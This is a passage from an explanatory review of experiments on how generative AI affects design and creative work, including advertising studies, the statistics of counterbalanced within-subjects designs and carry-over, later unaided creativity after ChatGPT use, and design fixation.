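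Two other field studies favour AI. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports a study on Google's advertising network in which fully AI-generated advertisements had a click rate 19 percent higher than human-made ones. Human-made advertisements altered with AI did no better than the originals. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company in which the AI-generated set averaged a click rate of 0.98 percent, compared with 0.65 percent for a professional designer's work. Software helped the marketers in that campaign find the AI images most likely to do well.

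AI images seem to attract more clicks in some campaigns. But these studies compare finished advertisements from different sources, and do not test how the same person designs with and without AI. The participants in the experiment by Fu and colleagues had 25 minutes, little experience and no feedback from an audience. AI did not make their work more useful, but that result may be specific to those conditions.

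### Could the judges tell which advertisements used AI?

Nobody told the judges which advertisements involved AI, but they may still have guessed. One client wrote that some images looked "super AI generated, and not in a good way". The clients were in an especially good position to notice a recurring style because they saw the whole set.

In the study by Exner and colleagues, people judged more than 45 percent of the AI-generated advertisements to be definitely or probably human-made, so people often don't recognise AI images. Vivid colours were one reason people suspected AI, and the clients in the student experiment repeatedly mentioned bright colours. However, DALL-E 3 and the older generator used on Taboola have different styles, so the 45 percent figure may not apply to DALL-E 3 images.

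Recognizing AI work could have affected the judges' creativity ratings in either direction. If they marked down designs they took for AI work, the true gain would be larger than the measured one. If they found the AI look exciting, the true gain would be smaller.

The Taboola data suggest that looking AI-made makes an advertisement less useful. AI images that people took for human work got more clicks than human-made images, while those that looked like AI did not. If the same was true of the student advertisements, a recognisable AI style could have hidden a gain in usefulness. But a real audience would react to that style too, so the penalty would be part of the advertisement's actual effect and not just an error in the ratings.

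Fu and colleagues do not report asking the judges afterwards to guess which advertisements involved AI, which would have tested whether they could spot its style. The volunteers saw only ten advertisements each, so they had less chance than the clients to learn the style, but they rated the AI-assisted advertisements more creative by about the same margin. This is some evidence that spotting the style did not drive the main result.

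### Did using AI change how people thought afterwards?

After each design session, participants took two tests without AI. In one, they listed unusual uses for two everyday objects, with two minutes for each object. A researcher counted the uses (fluency) and the different kinds of use (flexibility), and scored the uses for originality. In the other, they had three minutes to solve anagrams, such as turning "lamp" into "palm". They also reported their mood and their confidence in their abilities.

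None of these measures differed significantly between the two conditions. Because the tests came straight after a single 25-minute session, they can't show whether months of using AI would change someone's abilities.

The published paper also reports a gain among people who had never used AI design tools. They listed an average of 14.3 uses after the AI session and 12.5 after the session without AI. Their flexibility scores were 12.3 and 10.2. Experienced users showed no significant difference. Fu and colleagues suggest that AI stimulates newcomers and that the benefit fades as people get used to it.

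This is weak evidence, partly because the subgroup is small. The paper reports that 24 of the 36 participants had used AI for design, which leaves 12 newcomers, and its averages fit a group of 12. But its participant list shows 14 who had never used it.

The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. Eight measures in four subgroups make 32 comparisons, and if AI had no effect, one or two would still be expected to have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Three did, including fluency and flexibility among the newcomers, which tend to rise together because someone who lists more uses usually lists more kinds of use. The third, which Fu reports in the preprint, was that native English speakers felt less relaxed after using AI. The published paper mentions a difference by native language but gives no figures for it.

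Fu and colleagues report no test that directly compares the newcomers' gain with the experienced users' gain. Without one, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. Even a real difference would not show that the benefit fades, because the newcomers and the experienced users were different people. Following the same newcomers over several months would test this properly.

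Participants also took no test before designing, so it's unclear whether the newcomers scored higher after the AI session because AI stimulated them or because designing without it tired them out. And while half of all the participants started with AI, the 12 newcomers weren't necessarily split evenly. If eight of them used AI second, some of the apparent gain could come from practice, since they would already have taken the test once.

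## How order and carry-over distort with-and-without comparisons

Counterbalancing the order of sessions evens out ordinary practice and tiredness, but not every effect a first session can have on a second. The remaining effects matter in experiments like the one by Fu and colleagues, where participants worked on the same brief twice with only a short rest in between.

### Period effects and carry-over

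A period effect is a change from the first session to the second that happens regardless of which condition came first. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) gives the example of people who solve problems first in silence and then with music. They might do better the second time because they know the format, or worse because they are tired, and neither change would be due to the music.

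Suppose AI raises a design's rating by 0.8 points, and practice raises everyone's second design by 0.3. People who start with AI will appear to gain only 0.5 points from it, because practice has improved their solo design. People who start alone will appear to gain 1.1. The average of 0.5 and 1.1 is 0.8, so counterbalancing gives the right answer.

Averaging cancels the effect of practice only if both orders count equally. If 24 people start with AI and 12 start alone, a simple average over all 36 gives 0.7, because 24 solo designs benefited from practice and only 12 AI designs did. Researchers can correct this by averaging within each order first and then averaging the two results.

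Carry-over is an effect of the first condition on the work done in the second. If both kinds of session give people the same amount of general design practice, any improvement from that practice is a period effect. If people learn more about composition from an hour with an image generator than from an hour alone, the extra learning is carry-over.

### How one design session can affect the next

Carry-over happens most obviously when a designer reuses an idea. Someone who starts alone and thinks of a night train for a library poster can ask the generator for one in the next session, and someone who starts with AI can redraw the generator's best composition by hand. Both second designs benefit, but the hand-drawn one probably benefits more, because the generator produces a finished composition with colours and lighting, while the solo session may only produce an idea that the generator would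 have suggested anyway.

Remembering AI images can also improve one outcome while worsening another. It might raise the rating of a person's solo poster but narrow the range of ideas they consider. If the generator showed many people similar pictures, their solo posters might also look alike. An experimenter who then compared the diversity of the AI and solo posters would underestimate how much diversity the AI removes, because half the solo posters came from people who had just used it.

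Knowing the brief helps everyone in the second session, so it is mostly a period effect. But it could help more when that session uses AI, since people who understand the client can write better requests. Tiredness may also carry over unevenly. If designing alone takes more effort, people who do it first will start their second session more tired than people who use AI first.

People may also work less hard once the tool is gone, having just watched it produce in seconds what now takes them twenty minutes. This would make the solo designs of those who started with AI worse, and so make the AI look better than it is. Ho and Min's invented drug trial has the same structure. Only the patients who take an opioid painkiller first suffer withdrawal during the placebo period. Ho and Min have the regulator conclude that the drug increases pain, but by their own algebra the error goes the other way,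 because withdrawal makes the placebo look worse and the drug look better than it is.

### What remains after counterbalancing

In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) use a few lines of algebra to show exactly how much carry-over ends up in the estimate.

The table shows the average rating in each session, using invented numbers. The average rating of a solo design made in the first session is B = 4.0, the true effect of AI is T = 0.8, and the period effect is P = 0.3. The carry-over from an AI session to the solo design that follows is a = 0.6, and the carry-over from a solo session to the AI design that follows is s = 0.2.

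| Order | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then alone | B + T = 4.8 | B + P + a = 4.9 |
| Alone, then AI | B = 4.0 | B + P + T + s = 5.3 |

The carry-over gap, G, is s − a, which here is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. There are three ways to estimate the effect of AI:

- The first-period comparison subtracts the solo designs from the AI designs in the first session only. This gives (B + T) − B = T, or 0.8, which is correct.
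- The second-period comparison does the same in the second session. This gives (B + P + T + s) − (B + P + a) = T + G, or 0.4.
- The pooled estimate is the average of the other two, T + G/2, or 0.6.

Counterbalancing cancels out the period effect, P, as intended, but half of the carry-over gap remains. Recruiting more people doesn't remove it, because a larger experiment only makes the estimate of 0.6 more precise.

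Carry-over does not bias the average if it is equally large in both directions. If a and s were both 0.6, G would be zero and the pooled estimate would be 0.8. Researchers therefore have to justify assuming that the two average carry-overs are equal, not that there was no carry-over.

In this example, AI looks less helpful than it was because people learned something from using it. Those who used AI first averaged 4.8 on their AI designs and 4.9 on the solo designs they made afterward. Someone who looked only at that group might conclude that AI had made their designs slightly worse.

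The algebra assumes the effect of AI is the same in both sessions. If people get more out of an image generator once they know the brief, the difference between working with and without AI will be larger in the second session, even without carry-over. Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, prove that researchers cannot distinguish carry-over from an effect that changes over time if their experiment uses only these two orders.

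### Why researchers use both sessions anyway

A hypothetical experiment with 36 designers, 18 in each order, can show how much precision researchers gain by comparing each designer with themselves. In this example, ratings have a standard deviation of 1 across designers in every session, and each designer's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5.

In the first-period comparison, each average of 18 ratings has a variance of 1/18, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 1/18 + 1/18 = 1/9. Its standard error is the square root of 1/9, or 0.33.

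The pooled estimate uses each person's AI rating minus their solo rating. Because the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, this difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The researcher averages the differences within each order, then averages the two results. This estimate has a variance of ¼ × (1/18 + 1/18) = 1/36, so its standard error is 0.17, half that of the first-period comparison.

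An experiment in which each person designed only once would need 144 people to be this precise. Having each person design twice reduces the number needed, partly because each person produces two designs and partly because those designs are correlated. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that a clinical trial that gives every patient both treatments can in theory be as precise as an ordinary trial while using half as many patients, and that the correlation reduces the number further.

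### Why a test for carry-over rarely helps

Researchers might check the data for a carry-over gap and pool the sessions only if there isn't one. To estimate the gap, they would subtract the first-period comparison from the second-period comparison. This equals the total rating over both sessions in the group that started alone, minus the total in the group that started with AI. In the example, that is (4.0 + 5.3) − (4.8 + 4.9) = −0.4.

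Totals are much noisier than differences because a talented designer scores high in both sessions. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels out that talent, while adding them counts it twice. Each person's total has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, so the estimated gap has a variance of 3/18 + 3/18 = 1/3 and a standard error of 0.58.

To have 80 percent power, an experiment needs a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 above that line for four out of five estimates to clear it. Multiplying by 2.8 gives the smallest true values that 36 designers can reliably detect:

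| What the researcher is trying to detect | Standard error | Smallest true value for 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI, pooled | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Effect of AI, first period only | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Carry-over gap | 0.58 | 1.6 |

These figures are in standard deviations and are slightly optimistic for such a small sample. The correlation of 0.5 is also an assumption. The median correlation in the political surveys that Liu and Zhang reviewed was about 0.27, which would change the figures to 0.56, 0.93 and 1.5.

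The test therefore has little power to detect carry-over. If one rating point is one standard deviation, the gap of −0.4 in the example would produce a significant result only about 11 percent of the time. Detecting it with 80 percent power would take about 590 designers. With that many designers, the first-period comparison alone could detect an effect of less than a quarter of a standard deviation, so there would be little need to pool the periods.

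Liu and Zhang show that this holds generally when people's two scores are positively correlated and the gap is no larger than the treatment effect. They also demonstrate it with data from 453 Americans, who rated on a three-point scale how much the government should spend on "welfare" and, separately, on "assistance to the poor". The wording effect was only about 0.28 points. The test found no gap in the original data, and it still found none after Liu and Zhang created one by subtracting 0.2 points from the second answers of everyone in one order.

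### Choosing the analysis after the test

Some clinical researchers plan to test for carry-over, report the pooled estimate if the result is not significant, and otherwise use only the first period. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, a trial of a dementia drug, used two tests for carry-over, with a plan to analyze only the first period if either was significant.

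This makes the confidence intervals misleading, because when the test misses a real gap, the researcher reports a narrow interval centred on the wrong value.

The test also causes a problem when no gap exists. It is still significant one time in twenty by chance, usually when the first-period comparison is unusually high or low. The researcher therefore switches to the first-period estimate when it is most likely to be far off. With the 36 designers above and no gap, the reported interval would contain the true effect less than half the time after such a switch. Across all experiments, whether or not the researcher switched, it would contain the true effect about 92 or 93 percent of the time instead of the intended 95.

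Liu and Zhang get almost the same figure, 92.4 percent, when they simulate experiments like the welfare one with no gap. With a gap of 0.19 points, coverage falls to 43 percent. In another simulation, coverage fell to about 37 percent as the sample grew, because the pooled interval narrowed around the wrong value. Coverage recovered only when the sample was large enough for the test to reject pooling almost every time. The statistician P. R. Freeman had already concluded in 1989 that the two-step method was too misleading to be of practical use.

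### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers can avoid carry-over by analysing only the first session. This discards half the designs and makes the comparison less precise. With 36 designers, the smallest reliably detectable effect rises from 0.47 to 0.93 standard deviations.

If people design for a different client each time, they can't simply reuse an idea. The briefs may differ in difficulty, so each has to appear equally often with AI and without it, and equally often first and second. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025), an experiment on an AI coding assistant, does this with two tasks and four groups of programmers. People may still get tired, though, or apply a general approach they picked up from the AI. Using different briefs may also lower the correlation between a person's two ratings, which would make the pooled estimate less precise.

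The same experiment has a 15-minute break between tasks. Drug trials use longer gaps, called washout periods, so that the first drug can leave the body. *The Use and Reporting of the Cross-Over Study Design in Clinical Trials* found that 60 of 218 trials used a washout period and 119 did not mention washout. Fifteen minutes will relieve tiredness, but a designer won't forget a lesson or a memorable image that quickly. A week might work better, but some people won't come back, and others will have used AI in the meantime.

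To account for carry-over, Liu and Zhang recommend a regression that includes the condition, the period and their interaction, which lets the effect of AI differ between sessions. This model handles unequal groups correctly but adds no new information. Its coefficient for AI is the first-period comparison, and its interaction term is the estimated difference in AI's effect between the two sessions. The researcher still has to decide whether to assume that this difference is zero.

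In a simulation in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, adjusting for carry-over made a real effect harder to detect. When there was carry-over, adding a term for it to the analysis removed an error of 0.5 in an effect of 2.0, but tripled the variance of the estimate and cut power from 63 to 43 percent. When there was no carry-over, adding the term cut power from 85 to 43 percent.

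Researchers have to add groups to get new information. Jiang and Ding show that if some people use AI twice and others work alone twice, researchers can estimate both carry-over and a change in the effect of AI. For example, they can compare second-session solo designs by people who had just used AI with those by people who had just worked alone. Ho and Min similarly suggest randomising people again before the second session. But splitting 36 designers into four groups leaves only nine in each.

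Alternatively, everyone could design alone first, and a random half could get AI in the second session. Everyone would then have the same history, so there would be no carry-over gap, and the researcher could use the first rating to adjust for talent. With 36 people and a correlation of 0.5 between the two ratings, this adjustment would lower the smallest detectable effect from 0.93 to about 0.81 standard deviations. The comparison would measure AI's effect on people who have already designed alone, which may differ from its effect on people starting fresh.

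A between-subjects experiment avoids the problem because each person does only one session. It would take 144 people to match the precision of 36 people working twice, but the number of sessions would only double, from 72 to 144. If recruiting is easy and sessions are the main expense, the extra sessions may be worthwhile.

### How large would the gap have to be?

Researchers can run a sensitivity analysis on experiments that are already finished. They calculate how large a carry-over gap would have to be to change the conclusion, rather than testing whether one exists. Liu and Zhang give a formula for the smallest gap that would make a significant result non-significant, as a multiple of the pooled estimate: 2 × (1 − 1.96/t), where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. For a positive effect, that gap is twice the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, because only half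 the gap enters the estimate.

We can check the advertising experiment this way, but only roughly, because Fu and colleagues used a more complicated model. Their estimate for the clients' creativity ratings was 0.81, with an interval starting at 0.45. For carry-over to explain this result, earlier solo work would have to help the AI designs by at least 0.90 more than earlier AI work helped the solo designs, which is more than the estimated effect itself. This seems unlikely, so carry-over probably doesn't explain away the finding that AI raised creativity ratings.

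The finding that AI made no difference to usefulness is less certain. The clients' estimate was 0.02, and a gap of −0.4 would hide a true gain of about 0.2.

### Should researchers use these experiments at all?

Ho and Min advise against using counterbalanced within-subjects experiments to estimate an average effect. They accept that such experiments are useful when participants are scarce or expensive, but argue that researchers can rarely verify in advance that carry-over is equal in both directions. One of their examples resembles using an AI tool. If a problem-solving prompt changes how people approach later problems, those who receive it first also do better on the problems they later solve without it, a benefit that those who receive it second don't get.

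Liu and Zhang endorse the design, provided that researchers explain why they expect a negligible gap and report a sensitivity analysis. They base this partly on a review of published political science. Across eight papers with significant results, the estimated gap averaged 0.35 times the pooled estimate, whereas the gap needed to overturn significance averaged 1.17 times the pooled estimate. The conclusions about direction were therefore fairly safe, but in five of the eight papers the estimated gap had made the effect look smaller.

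Larger experiments have had similar results. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) randomly varied the design of six survey experiments with 13,163 Americans. Asking people twice instead of once shrank the estimated effects by an average of 20 percent but typically halved the standard errors. In the three experiments where people saw both versions of a question, the average shrinkage was 15 percent and not statistically significant, partly because one result was strongly in the opposite direction. Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage. Jordan and colleagues still recommend measuring people twice in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias.

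In the invented example with 36 designers, the pooled estimate averages 0.6 instead of the true 0.8, but it varies so much less than the first-period estimate that its typical error is smaller, at 0.26 points compared with 0.33. The first-period estimate is more accurate only above about 75 designers. However, the pooled estimate looks more certain than it is. With 36 designers, its 95 percent confidence interval would contain the true effect only about 78 percent of the time.

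The two papers agree on the algebra and differ mainly on whether researchers can make a convincing case for equal carry-over. That case is easier to make for a survey, where answering a question takes seconds, than for a design experiment, where people may leave the first session with a finished picture to copy. Ho and Min's objection is strong if both sessions use the same brief. The pooled result can still show whether AI helps if a sensitivity analysis supports it, but an estimate of how much it helps should appear next to the first-period result.

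### How researchers handle this in practice

Software engineering has faced the same problem for longer, because its researchers often have the same programmers try two tools or methods. In 2015, Sira Vegas and two colleagues published guidelines for analysing such experiments. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) examined 67 experiments from 48 papers that cited those guidelines.

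They looked for four threats in each experiment: practice or tiredness, a more favourable order, differences between people, and carry-over. In 47 percent of cases, the paper neither dealt with the threat nor mentioned it. Only two experiments included carry-over in the statistical model, six tested for it separately, and 17 acknowledged it as a limitation. In the other 42, researchers either ignored carry-over or said their design had dealt with it. Only three experiments had a washout period, with reported lengths ranging from 30 minutes to a day.

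The figure of two out of 67 is a little harsh, because an experiment with only two orders can't isolate carry-over however good the statistical model is, and in some such cases an acknowledgement is enough under the guidelines. But these papers all cited the guidelines, so other papers in the field probably do worse. The median experiment had 21 participants. Under the same assumptions as before, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only a carry-over gap larger than two standard deviations.

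## Design students tested with AI and without it

Researchers can test whether working with AI changes what people do afterwards by taking the AI away and comparing people who had used it with people who had worked alone. They have done this with design students at least once but published few details, so experiments on written ideas are also worth considering.

### Posters made two weeks apart

*The Effect of Generative AI on Design Students' Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment with 61 university students in southern China. Each student made one poster with the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E and another with traditional tools (Adobe software and handmade methods). The researchers randomly chose which students would start with AI. Unlike the participants in the advertising experiment, these students had a different theme for each poster and two weeks between sessions.

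Experts who did not know which posters were made with AI gave those posters higher ratings. The reported partial eta squared is 0.545, meaning that the choice of tools explains 54.5% of the variation in ratings after setting aside differences between students. If this comes from a standard comparison of each student's two posters, it corresponds to a t-statistic of about 8.4. If the correlation between a student's two ratings were 0.5, the gain would be about 1.1 standard deviations, roughly three times the gain in clients' ratings in the advertising experiment.

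Carry-over is unlikely to explain a result this large, though it could have made the gain look somewhat larger or smaller than it was. By Liu and Zhang's formula, the result would become non-significant only if the carry-over gap were about one and a half times the estimated effect. The abstract gives no scores by order. Those scores might not have settled the matter anyway, because under the assumptions used earlier for 36 designers, an experiment with 61 could reliably detect only a gap of more than 1.2 standard deviations.

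The change of theme could also have biased the result, depending on how the researchers assigned themes. If every student had the same theme in the first session, any difference in difficulty is a period effect and cancels out. If one theme always went with AI, some of the gain might come from that theme being easier. The abstract calls the themes "different but comparable" but doesn't explain how the researchers matched them to tools.

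The students also reported less confidence in their critical thinking when they used AI, with an effect size of 0.86. They were rating themselves, and they may have been right that they did less of the thinking when AI did part of the job. Better posters and lower confidence are puzzling together only if confidence tracks ability, though the abstract calls the combination a paradox.

In focus groups, students described choosing prompts as the hardest part of working with AI. The abstract links this effort to the better posters. But the experiment varied the tools, not how much thought students put into their prompts, so it can't show that more thought led to better posters.

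### Concepts made without ChatGPT and then with it

Design students' work is not always rated higher when they use AI. In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026) studied 35 students on a user experience course designing shared spaces, such as a meeting place for citizens, developers and government. As homework over two weeks, each student developed three concepts without generative AI, then three more for the same brief with ChatGPT.

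Everyone worked alone first and with ChatGPT second. The researchers wanted to keep ChatGPT's ideas out of the unaided concepts, which is reasonable, but a fixed order creates a bigger problem. In the notation used earlier, subtracting first-session solo work from second-session AI work gives T + P + s, which is the effect of AI plus the whole period effect plus any carry-over from working alone. With the invented numbers from that example, the result would be 1.3 when the true effect is 0.8.

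Two professional designers, who didn't know which concepts were made with ChatGPT, rated 214 concepts on originality, clarity, and how well they addressed the problem and might solve it. They focused on the written descriptions because the quality of the drawings varied so much. The median score for a concept was 3.25 out of 5 without ChatGPT and 3.37 with it. When the researchers averaged each student's concepts first, the medians were 3.37 without ChatGPT and 3.29 with it. Neither difference was close to statistically significant.

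The researchers calculated that the study had 80 percent power to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation, which is about a quarter of a point on this scale. It could easily have missed a smaller gain or loss. The order of the two sets could also have hidden a larger effect. Students who have already used their three favourite ideas may struggle to think of a fourth, and ChatGPT may have helped just enough to make up for that. Or practice may have improved the second set while ChatGPT made it worse.

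### Confidence, engagement and the warning about dependence

The students' own ratings changed more than the experts' did. The table shows median agreement with each statement on a five-point scale.

| Statement (shortened) | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| I came up with creative ideas | 4 | 3 |
| I feel confident with my design choices | 4 | 3 |
| The process stimulated creative thinking | 4 | 3 |
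| I felt in the flow | 4 | 3 |
| My energy level was high | 3 | 2 |
| I felt engaged throughout | 3 | 3 |
| The concepts were useful | 4 | 3 |
| The concepts were novel | 3 | 3 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for novelty. Engagement fell too, although its median stayed the same.

Before starting, students had also rated their confidence that they could find a creative solution, and the median was 4. It stayed at 4 after the first three concepts and fell only after the ChatGPT concepts. Krajcer and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT caused the drop. But the ChatGPT concepts were also the second set students produced for the same brief, so boredom or a shortage of ideas would explain the timing just as well. Students are also especially likely to tire towards the end of a two-week assignment.

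The written comments are better evidence that ChatGPT contributed to this. Sixteen students described less pride or ownership, and one wrote, "I felt less proud of my ideas". Thirty mainly asked ChatGPT for a complete concept, often by giving it the brief or the design question, and eight described copying and pasting the answer. Using ChatGPT like this leaves a designer with little to do. The students had the free version, ChatGPT 3.5, which was much weaker than current models. People who use a better model to question or develop their own ideas may feel differently. Even so, the students' median rating of ChatGPT as a tool for generating ideas was 4, and only three of the 35 rated it negatively.

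The students who finished the study may not be typical of the course. Of 96 students enrolled, 63 agreed to take part and 35 handed in all the materials. The researchers acknowledge that these may have been the students most interested in reflecting on how they use AI.

Krajcer and colleagues warn of a possible cycle in which students rely on ChatGPT, engage less, lose confidence in their own creativity and then rely on it more. They describe the cycle as speculative and call for longer studies to test it. Their experiment measured at most the first step. No student designed without ChatGPT after using it, so the results can't show whether anyone became dependent or less able.

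### Designing furniture without the AI

An experiment at Oklahoma State University did include that step. Chandrasekera (2025) described it in The Conversation, a website where academics write about their research. Forty design students, split into two groups, designed urban furniture, such as public benches. One group could use a tool that turned written descriptions into pictures, and the other worked without AI. Both groups then refined their designs by hand or with design software. Neither group could use AI for a second task.

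The researchers scored each design on its novelty, how effectively it solved the problem, and how detailed and complete it was. They measured how mentally demanding and frustrating the students found the work with a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. According to *This Research Says AI Can Make You More Creative*, an article from the interior designers' association IIDA, the groups were equal in size and the researchers anonymised the designs before analysing them. The group that had started with AI scored higher for creativity in both tasks and found both less demanding.

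This comparison is needed to estimate a, the carry-over from an AI session to later solo work. Both groups did the second task alone, and only their earlier experience differed. If the groups were otherwise equal, AI use improved the students' later designs. Chandrasekera wrote that the improvement was "likely" due to learning. The claim is firmer in the IIDA article, which reads, "there is a learning effect that carries forward when using AI".

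A group of better designers would also have scored higher both times. Neither account mentions random assignment or a test before the first task, and neither gives the groups' scores. Random assignment would have made a difference in talent less likely, but with 20 students in each group, one group can still easily be a third of a standard deviation better by chance. The second task would then measure that same difference again, and the result could be mistaken for confirmation of an effect of AI.

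Another possible explanation is that students reused ideas they remembered from the first brief. The second brief was for a similar piece of furniture, and Chandrasekera noted that the image tool had introduced unexpected details such as natural shapes and textures. A student who had seen a bench shaped like a leaf could draw another one from memory. That would still count as carry-over and would bias a pooled estimate in the same way as learning, but it would not mean that the student had become better at designing. A second brief for something quite different, such as a website or a lamp, would help separate memory from learning.

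The first task may also have tired the AI group less, leaving them more energy for the second even if they had learned and remembered nothing.

### What people can do after using a language model

Experiments outside design have more participants and report their methods more fully. Kumar and colleagues asked 460 people to think of unusual uses for objects. Participants got AI ideas, AI strategies or no help before a final round that everyone did unaided. A language model trained on human ratings scored the originality of their answers.

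People who had seen strategies produced less original ideas in the final round than people who had worked alone throughout (p = 0.009), and their ideas were also less varied. People who had seen ready-made ideas reported finding the final round easier, much as the furniture students did, but they did not differ significantly from those who had worked alone in originality or in the number of ideas.

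The second experiment used puzzles in which people look for a word that goes with three others. For *shelf*, *log* and *worm*, the answer is *book*. The 640 participants first solved three puzzles with no help, with an answer from the AI, or with AI guidance (related words). They then tried two more on their own. Those who had received guidance were right 10.6 percentage points less often than those who had received no help (confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The reported statistics suggest that the analysis treated each person's two answers as independent, so the true interval is probably a little wider. As in the first experiment, those who had received answers did not differ significantly from the unaided group.

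Kumar and colleagues found that a few minutes of AI coaching made people do worse on the next round. This finding is narrower than their warning that language models may hinder independent creativity. There was no clear after-effect when the AI supplied either ideas or answers. Image generators are more like those conditions because they give the designer something finished.

Even the coaching result might reflect missed practice rather than damage to anyone's thinking. The people who worked alone got three uninterrupted rounds of practice at exactly what the final round tested, while the coached people spent some of that time reading. The researchers also mention tiredness as a possible cause. The cause doesn't matter for a pooled estimate, because missed practice lowers later solo scores just as lost ability would.

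### A week with ChatGPT and a test a month later

Liu ran a longer experiment with 61 university students, randomly assigning 31 to use ChatGPT and 30 to work without it. Everyone worked unaided on the first and seventh days, and the ChatGPT group used the tool on the five days in between. Each day, the students listed unusual uses for an object and proposed new features for a company's product, such as a virtual reality headset. The second task is closer to design than any task Kumar and colleagues used. Thirty days after the experiment, the students listed uses for a sponge in a follow-up survey.

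ChatGPT helped students while they had it. On the seventh day, the former ChatGPT users averaged 3.90 for the creativity of their product ideas and the other students averaged 3.38, but the difference was not statistically significant. Liu concluded that the former users' creativity had returned to its ordinary level.

Most of the 0.52-point lead on the seventh day existed before anyone had used ChatGPT. On the first day, the group that was going to use it averaged 4.35 and the other group averaged 3.97, a difference of 0.38. The remaining 0.14 is about a tenth of a standard deviation, far too little to distinguish from chance. Without the first day's test, someone might have mistaken the whole lead for a sign of learning. The furniture experiment may have the same problem, but its public accounts don't include the information needed to check.

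The results from the 30-day survey are less clear. One of Liu's tables gives novelty scores of 2.56 for former ChatGPT users and 2.40 for the others. Another gives a difference of 3.69 in favour of the former users (p = 0.038), although the text reports no significant difference. The first table probably shows the average score per idea and the second the total per person. Multiplying each group's average by the number of kinds of use it listed, 5.39 and 4.27, gives a difference of about 3.6, close to the reported 3.69. If so, the former ChatGPT users had more ideas a month later, but hardly more novel ones.

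A month later, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were also more alike. Their average similarity was 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the other students, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the first day, the figures had been 0.35 and 0.36. Liu argues that ChatGPT therefore narrows people's creativity in the long run. But the month-later figures come from a single object. If students answered the survey away from the laboratory, some former users may also have gone back to ChatGPT, which could explain both their longer lists and the similarity of their ideas. On the seventh day, under supervision, similarity on the product task was nearly the same in the two groups (0.62 and 0.60). Kumar and colleagues found lingering similarity after AI strategies but not after AI ideas.

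### From listing ideas to designing

Listing uses for a sponge involves no client or drawing, and the ideas don't have to work. Kumar and colleagues told participants that their ideas could be "silly or strange", and acknowledge that their tasks were short and purely verbal. Their results are therefore more relevant to the first few minutes of a design project, when people are looking for ideas, than to the hours spent turning one into a finished poster.

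Participants also had little chance to reuse ideas in these tests, because they got a new object or puzzle each time. Finding no after-effect therefore shows that people's general ability to think of ideas has not changed much, but they might still have made a different poster if they had never seen the AI's version.

The same limit applies to the tests in the advertising experiment, where Fu and colleagues found no broad change in unaided thinking after a session with AI.

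### The direction of the bias

It is unclear whether using AI helps or harms later design work done without it. The furniture experiment suggests a benefit, but it may have compared unequal groups. The clearest evidence of harm comes from AI coaching on word tasks, but people who had received ideas or answers from AI later did about as well without it as people who had worked alone.

The pooled estimate of AI's effect would be too low if using AI first improved the designs students later made alone, and too high if it made those designs worse. The error would be half the size of this carry-over effect, if working alone first doesn't affect the designs students later make with AI.

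The measured after-effects suggest roughly how large this bias is. On the word puzzles, people did about a fifth of a standard deviation worse after AI guidance, which would make a pooled estimate too high by about 0.1. On product ideas, former ChatGPT users kept a lead of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would make the estimate too low by about 0.05. Errors of that size would barely matter to the poster experiment, which found a gain of about 1.1, but they could matter to an experiment that finds a gain of 0.2. Copying from one session to the next could produce a much larger error, and none of these experiments measured copying separately.

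None of them measured carry-over from working alone to working with AI either. Researchers would have to compare the AI designs of people who had just worked alone with those of people who had just used AI. Students who have struggled with a brief on their own might write better prompts, or they might only ask the generator to illustrate the idea they already have.

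## Sketching with an image generator after seeing an example

A designer who only asks an image generator to illustrate an idea they already have may be showing design fixation. A generator could reduce fixation by showing people things they would not have thought of, or increase it by giving them a polished picture of their first thought. In 2023, Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and four colleagues tested this for *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* by having people sketch characters for a chatbot. They took their method from experiments on designers more than thirty years earlier.

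### Copying a faulty coffee cup

In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith published experiments in which people worked alone to design objects such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Half got only a written brief, while the other half also saw a picture of an existing solution. The two groups produced similar numbers of designs, but the people who had seen the picture repeated more of its features.

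People might copy a feature because it is good, so Jansson and Smith chose examples with deliberate faults. The coffee-cup brief, reproduced in *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, ruled out straws and mouthpieces. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso (2017) explain in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* that the examples contradicted the briefs, and that people repeated the faulty features even when instructed not to. Jansson and Smith found this behavior, which they called "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts", in experienced designers as well as students.

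Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, doubt that all such copying is unconscious. A designer may reuse part of an example because it works and then concentrate on the rest. An example can also rule out an obvious idea for someone who wants to offer something new. If most people asked to draw a chatbot would think of a robot, someone who has already seen one has to think of something else, and may cover fewer kinds of idea without being mentally stuck. In an earlier study by the same group, people who saw examples at the start covered fewer kinds of idea than people who saw them after twenty minutes.

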